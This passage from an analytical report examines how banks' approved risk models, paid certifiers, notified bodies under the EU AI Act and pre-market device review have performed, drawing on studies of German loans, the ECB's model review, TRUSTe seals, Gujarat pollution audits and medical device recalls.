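| Probability of default within a year | 0.54% | 0.38% |
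| Risk weight | 76% | 65% |
| Capital needed per €100 million lent | €6.09 million | €5.19 million |

If the higher estimate is correct but the bank reports the lower one, its capital requirement on €10 billion of such loans is €90 million too low. That €90 million could support about €1.7 billion of further lending at the lower requirement. The borrowers are no less risky, but the bank has less capital to absorb losses if they default.

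A supervisor would have trouble proving that the estimate is too low. Among 1,000 borrowers, the higher estimate implies about five defaults a year and the lower one about four. Even if the lower estimate were right, five or more borrowers would default in about one year out of three. Under the formula, banks also gain most from underestimating the risk of their safest borrowers, whose estimates are hardest to check because they default least often.

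### German banks after approval

Behn and colleagues investigated whether banks acted on this incentive. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 had chosen to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

Supervisors approved the models for one loan portfolio at a time, and only after the bank had used them internally for at least three years. During the changeover, a bank's default estimates therefore determined its capital for loans under approved models, while the estimates it reported for loans still awaiting approval had no effect on capital.

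| Loans from the 45 banks | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under approved models | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Awaiting approval | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Default predictions under the approved models were too low in all five years, including the recovery after 2009. To rule out differences between borrowers, the researchers compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. Loan contracts commonly put a firm in default on all its loans if it defaults on one, so every bank should estimate a similar probability of default. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements.

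The gap was widest for the safest quarter of loans under approved models. Banks predicted that 0.06% of these would default, but 0.53% did. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of their loans under approved models, an increase of 76%.

The approved models were slightly better than the others at separating borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, so the supervisors had not simply let weak models through. Banks also did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But they underestimated 2009 defaults by 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped taking account of unfavourable impressions of a borrower, which can enter a model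 alongside the firm's accounts. An examiner approving the model beforehand could not have found this in its design or its old data.

A less damning explanation is that the bank with the most optimistic estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan. The researchers accept that this may have happened, but note that banks charged more interest on loans under approved models, as if they knew the risk was higher. That evidence is fairly weak, since the researchers had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small share of the loans. Stronger evidence is that banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year, because they had the most to gain. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud.

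The study covers company loans in one country around a financial crisis, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But it is a good reason to keep checking a model after approval, especially if approval makes a favourable result more valuable to the bank.

### The ECB's review

The ECB launched its own check of approved models in 2016. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. Of the investigations into models for consumers and small businesses, 67% found at least one severe fault in how the bank estimated the probability of default. For estimates of how much the bank would lose after a default, the share was 95%.

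Some of the faults were simple. A bank must calculate a default rate for each year and then average those rates. Several banks instead divided all their defaults by all their borrowers over the whole period, which gives more weight to years with more borrowers. In the ECB's example of a growing bank, this lowers the long-run default rate from 3.1% to 2.7%, because most of the borrowers arrived in years with low default rates.

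The ECB let banks keep using their models, but 74% of its 253 decisions imposed restrictions, such as minimum values. Together with model changes approved during the review, these restrictions raised risk-weighted assets under the models by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the basic 8% requirement, that increase requires about €22 billion more capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points on average.

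In its press release, the ECB (2021) attributed the increase to banks holding more risk than they had estimated. But in the full report, it attributed some findings to national authorities having interpreted the rules differently or given too little guidance, so the 12% increase does not measure underestimated risk alone.

Still, supervisors had originally approved models with basic errors, which inspectors found when they went back. Neither the review nor the German study can show how banks' models would have performed without approval. The requirement probably kept some worse models out of use, since German supervisors delayed those that gave unsatisfactory results.

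The ECB also found that some banks' validation teams were not independent enough, which is a reason to worry about the looser American wording.

The later Basel III rules rely less on finding every error. They set minimum default probabilities and limit how much capital a bank can save by using its own models.

### AI credit scoring

AI that scores consumers is high-risk under the AI Act but does not need assessment by a notified body, so outside scrutiny depends mostly on financial supervisors.

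William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines cover scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages, whether the lender built or bought them. According to DLA Piper (2026), models that calculate a bank's capital would typically fall outside the high-risk class unless the bank also uses them to score people.

A bank therefore needs permission for the model it uses to calculate its capital requirements, but not for a separate model it uses to decide who gets a mortgage. The two often overlap because EU capital rules require banks to use their approved ratings in lending decisions too, so the exclusion for capital models may help fewer banks than it first appears.

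A bank can meet most of the AI Act's quality management rules by following the governance rules in financial law, and its financial supervisor will normally serve as the market surveillance authority. In Germany, that supervisor is BaFin, which already checks compliance with the parts of the act in force, according to banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking*.

The European Banking Authority compared EU financial law with the AI Act and told the Commission that financial law already addresses key AI Act requirements. But Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* also reports that the ECB found only a few banks that had adapted their data management to AI. Banks may therefore have suitable rules but still need to do much of the work before the Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

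The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to capital models in July 2025. Banks must be able to explain such models adequately and show that better performance justifies the extra complexity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). The same test would suit models used only to score applicants, since a bank that cannot explain a score will struggle to tell customers why it rejected them.

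In the United States, SR 26-2 covers scoring by conventional machine-learning models but not by generative models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports closer attention from regulators but notes that a request for information creates no new rules. In the same OCC bulletin, the agency withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. Laws against credit discrimination still apply.

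### What AI assessors could borrow, and what is missing

Bank validators can compare thousands of predictions with actual defaults every year. Supervisors can question the bank's staff, examine its records and require the bank to hold more capital while it fixes a model. A notified body has far less contact with its client. AI providers could at least keep an inventory of their models and regularly compare predictions with outcomes without a change in the law.

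Outsiders learn little from bank supervision, however. Supervisors issue no public certificates for individual models, and the ECB's report gives totals without saying which banks had which faults, so a loan applicant cannot find out whether the model that scored them passed. Scrutiny also depends on who uses the model. If a bank and an online lender outside banking supervision buy the same scoring software, supervisors ask only the bank how it validated the software.

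Protecting the people a model scores is not the main purpose of these checks. The Federal Reserve defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", and a bank can make good profits while wrongly refusing some applicants. Like an employer, the bank never learns how the people it rejected would have done. If a model turned away 1,000 people from one district who would have repaid their loans, those rejections would add no defaults to the bank's records. The bank could test for wrongful rejections by lending small amounts to a random sample of applicants the model would reject. It would lose money on some of those loans, so few banks are likely to do this unless a supervisor requires it.

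## Who pays the certifier and who checks it

The provider of an AI system usually chooses the notified body that will assess it, pays the fee and can go to another body next time, so an assessor can lose money by being strict. Shipowners have the same arrangement with their classification societies, and Boeing similarly paid the salaries of the employees who checked its designs for the FAA.

### How the conflict works

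A notified body that refuses a certificate risks losing later audits, the renewal and work on the provider's other products. If it passes a weak system, it usually faces no consequences for a long time, because the harm may take years to appear and nobody may trace it to the assessment. The people harmed are not the notified body's clients and have no say in which body the provider hires.

The assessor also knows less about the system than the provider does, so even an impartial one can miss a defect that the provider left out of its file.

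The assessor's reputation, its liability and the risk of losing its designation discourage leniency, but all three depend on somebody discovering the error. Suppose a client whose future business is worth €200,000 threatens to leave over a failed test. If there is a 5% chance that anyone will ever trace a failure to a lenient certificate, the assessor's loss on discovery must exceed €4 million before refusing the certificate becomes more profitable. If the chance is 50%, the loss need only exceed €400,000.

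Reputation works best when the people who rely on a certificate can compare certifiers, as ship insurers can. Buyers of most CE-marked products see the same mark whichever body did the work, so a strict body can't charge more. Reputation may also fail inside a large firm. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 staff and a famous name to protect, yet it approved Enron's false accounts and collapsed in 2002. The partners who handled Enron gained from its fees, but the whole firm bore the loss.

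The shortage of notified bodies in Europe probably helps keep them strict for now. A body with a year's queue loses little when one client leaves. That will change if many new bodies enter the market and have to compete for work.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, or a bond to be repaid. Until about 1970, investors bought ratings by subscription, but since then the bond's issuer has usually paid for them. Before 2008, a bank that had packaged mortgages into bonds could show the deal to several agencies, hear their preliminary opinions and pay in full only for the ratings it used. A few large banks arranged most of these deals, so an agency that was strict about one deal risked losing dozens of others. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it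 rated triple-A in 2006.

Bad ratings alone don't prove bias, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that help separate bias from modelling error. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with issuers, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

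Shopping around for a certifier distorts results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three notified bodies each have a 10% chance of passing a defective system by mistake. A provider that can use only one has a 10% chance of getting the system certified. If it can try all three in turn, and their mistakes are independent, its chance is 27%.

### Why weak firms want a lenient seal

Websites in the 2000s could buy a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known American certifier of its kind. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up at websites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail, and installed programs the sites offered to look for spyware. The sample covered about half a million popular sites.

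| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

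An online shop that everybody already trusts gains few new customers from a privacy seal. An obscure site has more to gain. One such site, though certified, generated 485 emails a week to a test address. If the check is easy, the seal costs both sites about the same, so the weak site has more reason to buy it. A strict check mainly burdens weak sites, because they would have to change how they operate to pass. BBBOnLine evaluated its applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments and revoked only two seals in ten years. BBBOnLine's stricter programme did not win the market, and it had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed to new applicants.

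TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version of the study came out, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. These figures do not refute the finding, because the applicants may have been much worse than average to begin with. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict in the same way. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how well a seal indicated good conduct than about whether TRUSTe broke its own rules.

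When the law requires a certificate, careful and careless providers both have to apply, which removes this kind of selection. But careless providers can still look for the most lenient certifier.

### What undercover reporters heard from notified bodies

In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph made up an all-metal hip implant, modelled on one its maker had recalled. They wrote in its file that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. Reporters posing as the manufacturer approached 14 notified bodies in five countries.

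The certifying bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), which reprints the journal's press release. Certificate prices ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Only a few bodies said they would insist on a clinical study, and one in Hungary said clients rarely "if ever" failed. An official at ITC, a Czech body, said ITC was on the side of manufacturers and "not on the side of patients". ITC's fee also depended on whether the product passed, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*.

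The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reports in *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants* that EVPU, a Slovakian certification body, offered to "cross the line" into giving advice, which the law forbade, and later provisionally approved the design.

Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that EVPU declined to comment and ITC said it had obeyed the law. It also reports that SGS, whose Budapest office had advised the reporters on marketing the hip, said its technical review would have caught the fault. Hungary's health authority investigated the Hungarian bodies and cleared them. According to the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, the bodies had known of the risks and had issued no certificate,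 contract or even offer, because the reporters supplied too little data. In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, said its members accepted stronger supervision and had made their voluntary code of conduct compulsory.

Two years later, the Dutch television reporter Jet Schouten ran a cruder test, using a file for a pelvic implant illustrated with photographs of a net for mandarin oranges. According to the file, the product would permanently injure 30% of the women who received it. ICIJ (2019) reports that three notified bodies reviewed the file and none raised a safety concern. TÜV Austria, one of the bodies Schouten's programme visited, protested in *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014) that the editing had made hidden-camera conversations look like the outcome of the approval process.

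TÜV Austria has a point, because neither investigation ended in a full certificate, and the mandarin net could not have received one without proof of a factory. The tests therefore can't show how many dangerous devices got through. They are better evidence that manufacturers could shop around for a certifier, since a first meeting could reveal which bodies were cheap, quick and sympathetic. The AI Act requires providers to declare that they have not lodged the same application with another body, but they can still make enquiries like these before applying.

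### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly cost up to 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

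For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

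Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules to compare the groups. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

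Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the difference, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

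Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat checks all started together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors began to be paid for accuracy a year later, and reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped at the same time. This suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but the comparison is over time, not randomised. The higher fee would probably have done little by itself, because honest measurement cost the auditors about 26,000 rupees more per plant and their pay rose by only 21,000.

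Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart can expect similar numbers. A second assessor could likewise rerun a face-matching test on new photographs, but two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a provider's risk management is adequate. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

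### Which remedy fits which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | In the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by an authority | Providers shop for a lenient assessor | Only for systems under the AI Office, and for biometrics used by police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions |
| Pooled fees | Assessors depend on the client's money and undercut each other | No |
| Repeat checks | Nobody notices a careless or false assessment | Authorities can demand the files but need not recheck any fixed share |
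| Rotation | Assessor and client grow too close | No |
| Published refusals | A rejected provider tries elsewhere | Partly: notified bodies inform each other and their authority, but not the public |
| Liability | The assessor does not bear the harm it lets through | Insurance is compulsory, but national law decides who can sue |
| Overseer of auditors | An assessor is weak or biased in many cases | Yes: national notifying authorities, with the Commission behind them |

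Assigning certifiers to AI providers, instead of letting providers choose, addresses the conflict of interest most directly. The FDA also charges device makers fees, but they cannot take their applications to a rival agency. An authority could assign each AI provider to any notified body designated for its type of system. The authority would also have to control prices and waiting times, since providers could no longer leave an expensive or slow assessor.

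Pooling fees does little if providers still choose their assessors, because they can reward lenient ones with more work. The Gujarat experiment did not test a lasting way to raise the money, since the researchers supplied the central fund. A permanent scheme would need to charge providers.

Rotating auditors has a poor record by itself. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still filed false reports because each plant chose its next auditor. Three former heads of the American securities regulator argued for compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. For AI, a new assessor would also need time to learn a complicated system. Rotating individual staff within a notified body, as EU device law requires, loses less knowledge.

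When notified bodies share refusals, a provider has less chance of passing by trying three in turn, because the second learns that the first refused it. Article 45 of the AI Act requires this sharing but does not mention providers who withdraw their application when they expect a refusal. EU device law requires notified bodies to report those withdrawals too, and the AI Act could copy that rule. Publishing refusals would also warn buyers, but it might expose a provider's unreleased products.

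Edelman suggests that certifiers should face negligence claims if they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. The women with PIP implants spent years in court, with different results in France and Germany, so under present law the threat of a lawsuit is too uncertain to guide an assessor's daily work. Liability also works poorly when victims cannot see or prove the harm.

After the Enron scandal, the United States created an overseer for company auditors that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects audit firms and can fine them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a similar "auditor of auditors" for the developers of the most capable AI models, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. But an overseer needs its own evidence. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest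 auditors, but it barely read audit reports because it assumed they were false.

A more radical option is to have a public agency do the certification. In 2008 the European Commission proposed moving the assessment of high-risk medical devices to the European Medicines Agency. Industry and the notified bodies opposed this, while doctors, academics and patients largely supported it. By 2012 the Commission had dropped the proposal, citing the effect on the EU budget, manufacturers and innovation. ICIJ blames lobbying, and notes that the Commission relied on a consulting firm's studies without mentioning that industry groups had paid for them.

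Repeat checks are the easiest of these remedies to add to the AI Act, because notifying authorities can already demand a notified body's files, including the provider's documents. An authority could pick one in five certified biometric systems at random and pay a second laboratory to test them on new faces. The cost would be small in the first years because there would be few certificates.

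## Whether certification before deployment reduces incidents

Most of the evidence on this question comes from medical devices. Devices approved first in Europe, where checks were lighter, had almost three times the rate of safety alerts and recalls of devices approved first in the United States. Yet within the United States, devices that passed the strictest review had almost three times the recall rate of those that passed an easier one. Both findings can be right, because the first comparison is between regulatory systems and the second is between levels of review within one system.

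### What a fair test needs

The recall rate of certified products shows little about the effect of certification without an estimate of the rate for similar uncertified products. Where the law requires every product of a kind to be certified, no uncertified ones can be sold legally, so researchers have to compare countries, periods before and after a rule change, or stricter and looser reviews. Comparing stricter and looser reviews can show whether more checking helps, but not whether some checking is better than none.

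Comparing the incident rates of certified and uncertified products is fair only if both groups were equally dangerous before review. They seldom are, because legislators reserve the strictest review for the products that can do the most harm. Suppose 40 in 1,000 pacemakers would fail without a review and 25 with one, while 5 in 1,000 thermometers fail without a review. The review prevents 15 failures per 1,000 pacemakers, yet the reviewed pacemakers still fail five times as often as the unreviewed thermometers. Voluntary certification can look more effective than it is if the companies that apply were already more careful than their competitors.

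Studies should count incidents the same way for certified and uncertified products. Certification often brings a duty to report problems, so certified products can look worse because their makers report more. Studies should also adjust for how widely each product is used, since a scanner used in 1,000 hospitals will attract more complaints than one used in 10.

Measuring whether certification reduces rare incidents requires a large sample. If makers recall 5% of uncertified products and certification halves that share, a study needs about 900 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FDA's list contained only 903 AI devices in August 2024, about half the total needed for both groups.

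Even a large study of products on sale misses some of the incidents that certification prevents. Its data don't include dangerous products that assessors refused to certify, or faults that makers fixed because they expected an examination.

Random assignment would control for differences in risk, and it is sometimes feasible. California's workplace safety agency has to choose some of its inspections at random, which let researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that the agency had not picked. *Study*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, reports that the inspections made workplaces safer without destroying jobs. The Gujarat experiment randomly changed how plants got and paid their auditors, but every plant in it had an audit, so it could not compare audited plants with unaudited ones. If the European Commission ever extends outside assessment to hiring software,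 it could phase in the requirement for providers in random order and compare those that go first with those still waiting.

### Devices approved first in Europe or first in America

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, using alerts and recalls in regulators' databases up to January 2016.

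Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for time, type of treatment, regulatory route and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that devices approved first in Europe had alerts or recalls at 2.9 times the rate of those approved first in the United States. The 95% confidence interval for this hazard ratio runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

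The result suggests that stricter US evidence requirements kept out weak devices or led makers to improve them. The FDA required proof of effectiveness for high-risk devices, while European notified bodies certified only safety and performance.

The main weakness is that companies chose where to launch. If they took their most experimental designs to Europe because approval came sooner there, those devices would have had more problems under either system. The 232 devices include 103 that the United States had not approved at all. Some of their makers may have avoided the American market because they expected to fail its review, which would be an effect of the stricter review, but others may have had purely commercial reasons.

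Every device in the sample had a CE mark, so the study compares two levels of review and cannot show how either compares with no review. Europe has also tightened its device rules since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

### Recalls by American route

In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) studied devices that the FDA authorised from 2008 to 2017, following them to the end of 2019. Devices that went through the easier clearance process had a lower risk of recall than those that went through the stricter one, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

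| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the most serious kind of fault | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

After adjustment for medical specialty and time on the market, the hazard of a recall was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval as for cleared ones. For the most serious recalls, it was 7.3 times as high.

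These figures do not show that strict review fails, because the FDA reserves premarket approval for devices whose faults can kill, such as implantable pacemakers. It also requires studies after approval more often for these devices, and those studies uncover more faults. If 40% of the 310 devices would have been recalled under the easier route, premarket approval prevented about a third of those recalls, and the published figures would be the same.

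The FDA's record-keeping adds to the difference. When a manufacturer modifies a device that has premarket approval, it files a supplement, and the database lists any later recall under the original approval. A significantly changed 510(k) device gets a new entry. One premarket approval can therefore cover dozens of versions, each of which may have a fault.

Dubin and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies counted every supplement as a separate device, which made recalls after premarket approval look rare. Researchers who study AI systems that change every month will face the same choice. If they count each update as a new product, the share of products with an incident will fall even if users are no safer.

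### When the United States relaxed its requirements

A rule change for an existing type of device makes a better comparison, because the device's risk stays roughly the same. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in those types with the change in similar types that stayed in their class. If reports of serious injury fell by ten a year in the first group and by four in the second, the move's estimated effect would be six fewer reports a year.

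The FDA moved twelve types of medical device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from premarket approval to the less demanding 510(k) clearance. Rogers found no consistent change in deaths, hospitalisations or life-threatening events afterwards, although the study's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. Twelve device types are too few to rule out moderate harm.

Other device types, such as ventilator tubing, moved from 510(k) clearance to the lowest class, where makers generally only register their facilities. This change is the closest any of these device studies comes to comparing review with no review. After it, reports of hospitalisation were 61% to 71% lower than expected from the control groups. Deaths may have fallen by 40% to 70%, but from a base of only 0.2 a year per device type.

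Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, makers of many cleared devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to the FDA's clearance, and they lost that defence when clearance was no longer required. Safety improved more at large companies, which had assets to lose. A relaxation in 2015 covered devices whose makers already lacked this defence, and safety did not improve. On this account, removing review made devices safer only because liability became stricter at the same time.

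Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, questioned the safety data in an earlier draft of that paper. The FDA's database of adverse events began taking reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and voluntary reporters in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to the lowest class happened during the same decade. Counts from before a move may therefore be low because few people were reporting, which makes them a poor baseline.

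The 2025 version divides the reports for 15 device types by the number of medical procedures and finds a similar fall. This accounts for changes in how often the devices were used, but not for changes in who reported. The 2015 result doesn't show which explanation is right either. The main changes to the database were long past by then, so Fiedler's explanation would also predict no fall.

The FDA chose device types that it already considered safe enough for lighter rules, so Rogers's results are weak evidence about the effect of dropping review for pacemakers. Newer types did worse after a relaxation than older ones. Among types that left premarket approval, the fitted trend shows more harm for those on the market for less than about 30 years and less harm for older ones. For types that left 510(k) clearance, the cutoff is about 63 years. These cutoffs are unreliable, because the age trend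 was not statistically significant at the 5% level on a second measure of serious events. But the direction is plausible, because decades of use show how a contact lens fails, and no AI product has a comparable history.

Hwang and colleagues compared similar devices under two regulators, while Dubin and colleagues compared dangerous devices with less dangerous ones under the same regulator. Rogers held the type of device constant, but studied only types for which the FDA already expected review to matter least. The three studies' results are compatible with strict review preventing harm from new, high-risk devices and adding little for old, simple ones.

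### Recalls of AI medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference arises because many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a year or two, so they had not had time for late recalls.

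Devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from listed companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that listed companies sell more units, so more users find the faults.

A year later, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Windecker and colleagues' catalogue of 903 devices.

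| What the FDA summary states | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| The maker did a clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| The maker did no clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Nothing about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrinks after adjustment for other features. Devices whose summaries do not mention a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe the link as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

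Recall rates depended more on whether the product included hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of stand-alone programs. Equipment can overheat or break regardless of how good the AI is.

Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because their model included problem reports made after the devices were sold. If poor validation leads to faults, which lead to reports and then to a recall, adjusting for the reports hides part of the harm from poor validation. The two studies also cover mostly the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

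Both studies cover only devices that the FDA had authorised and examine which ones later had recalls, so neither measures an effect of certification. A company that validates its product well may also write better code and train its customers better, and these habits could explain the lower recall rate.

The figures from Windecker and colleagues show how misleading such associations can be. Makers recalled one of the 193 devices with a retrospective study, which uses existing data, but four of the 53 with a prospective study, which is the stronger design. Better trials do not cause recalls, so the more likely explanations are that makers ran prospective studies for riskier devices or that the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. The FDA could learn more by requiring clinical validation for some device types before others and comparing the results.

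### Why recalls are a poor measure of harm

All of these studies count a recall against the product, even though a prompt recall prevents harm. The manufacturer usually decides whether to recall a device, so a company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them and injure fewer people.

The official severity of a recall can also be a poor guide to the harm a device caused. The FDA placed the recall of DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant in its middle category, but according to Dubin and colleagues, the implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, whose recall was in the most serious category. Bayer withdrew its Essure sterilisation implant from the market after major safety concerns without a formal recall, so a count of recalls would miss it.

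Software makes the problem worse because a maker can correct a fault with an update that nobody labels a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count such updates. Some faults are never discovered. If a program misses more tumours in older women, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary oversight until somebody compares results by age.

Injuries, deaths and wrong decisions would be better measures, if someone other than the maker records them. Hospitals could link each AI reading to the patient's later diagnosis, but no equivalent record exists for rejected job applicants.

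The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there is no evidence on whether they reduce incidents. Waymo has a good safety record without federal approval, while the 737 MAX was fully certified and still had crashes. These cases are useful for understanding how oversight works, but two cases cannot show whether certification reduces incidents on average.

### Certified hospitals and workplaces

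Hospital accreditation is a form of management system certification. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state inspectors reviewed instead, using data on about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over.

According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, 10.2% of patients with common medical conditions died within 30 days at accredited hospitals, compared with 10.6% at unaccredited hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. For surgery, the 30-day death rate was 2.4% at both. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions, but patients reported a modestly better experience at unaccredited hospitals, as Lam and colleagues also found.

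Both groups had outside checks, so this is weak evidence against such checks but better evidence that private accreditors achieved no more than state inspectors did.

In a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 published articles with a statistical analysis and found that 135 favoured accreditation or certification. This count gives careful and careless studies equal weight, and journals may be less willing to publish studies that find no effect. Pellegrini argues more persuasively that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve.

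*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, also suggests a benefit. Of the 24 studies of patients' outcomes it covers, 15 reported positive effects and none reported an overall negative effect. The favourable results on mortality came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish, and other studies found no link between accreditation and lower mortality.

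A later study, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, compared hospitals before and after accreditation, which is a stronger design than comparing different hospitals once. It found no significant overall gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and a possible rise in deaths in hospital. Accredited hospitals may have begun to receive sicker patients, but that would not easily explain why deaths from heart attacks also rose, since heart attack patients are severely ill at any hospital.

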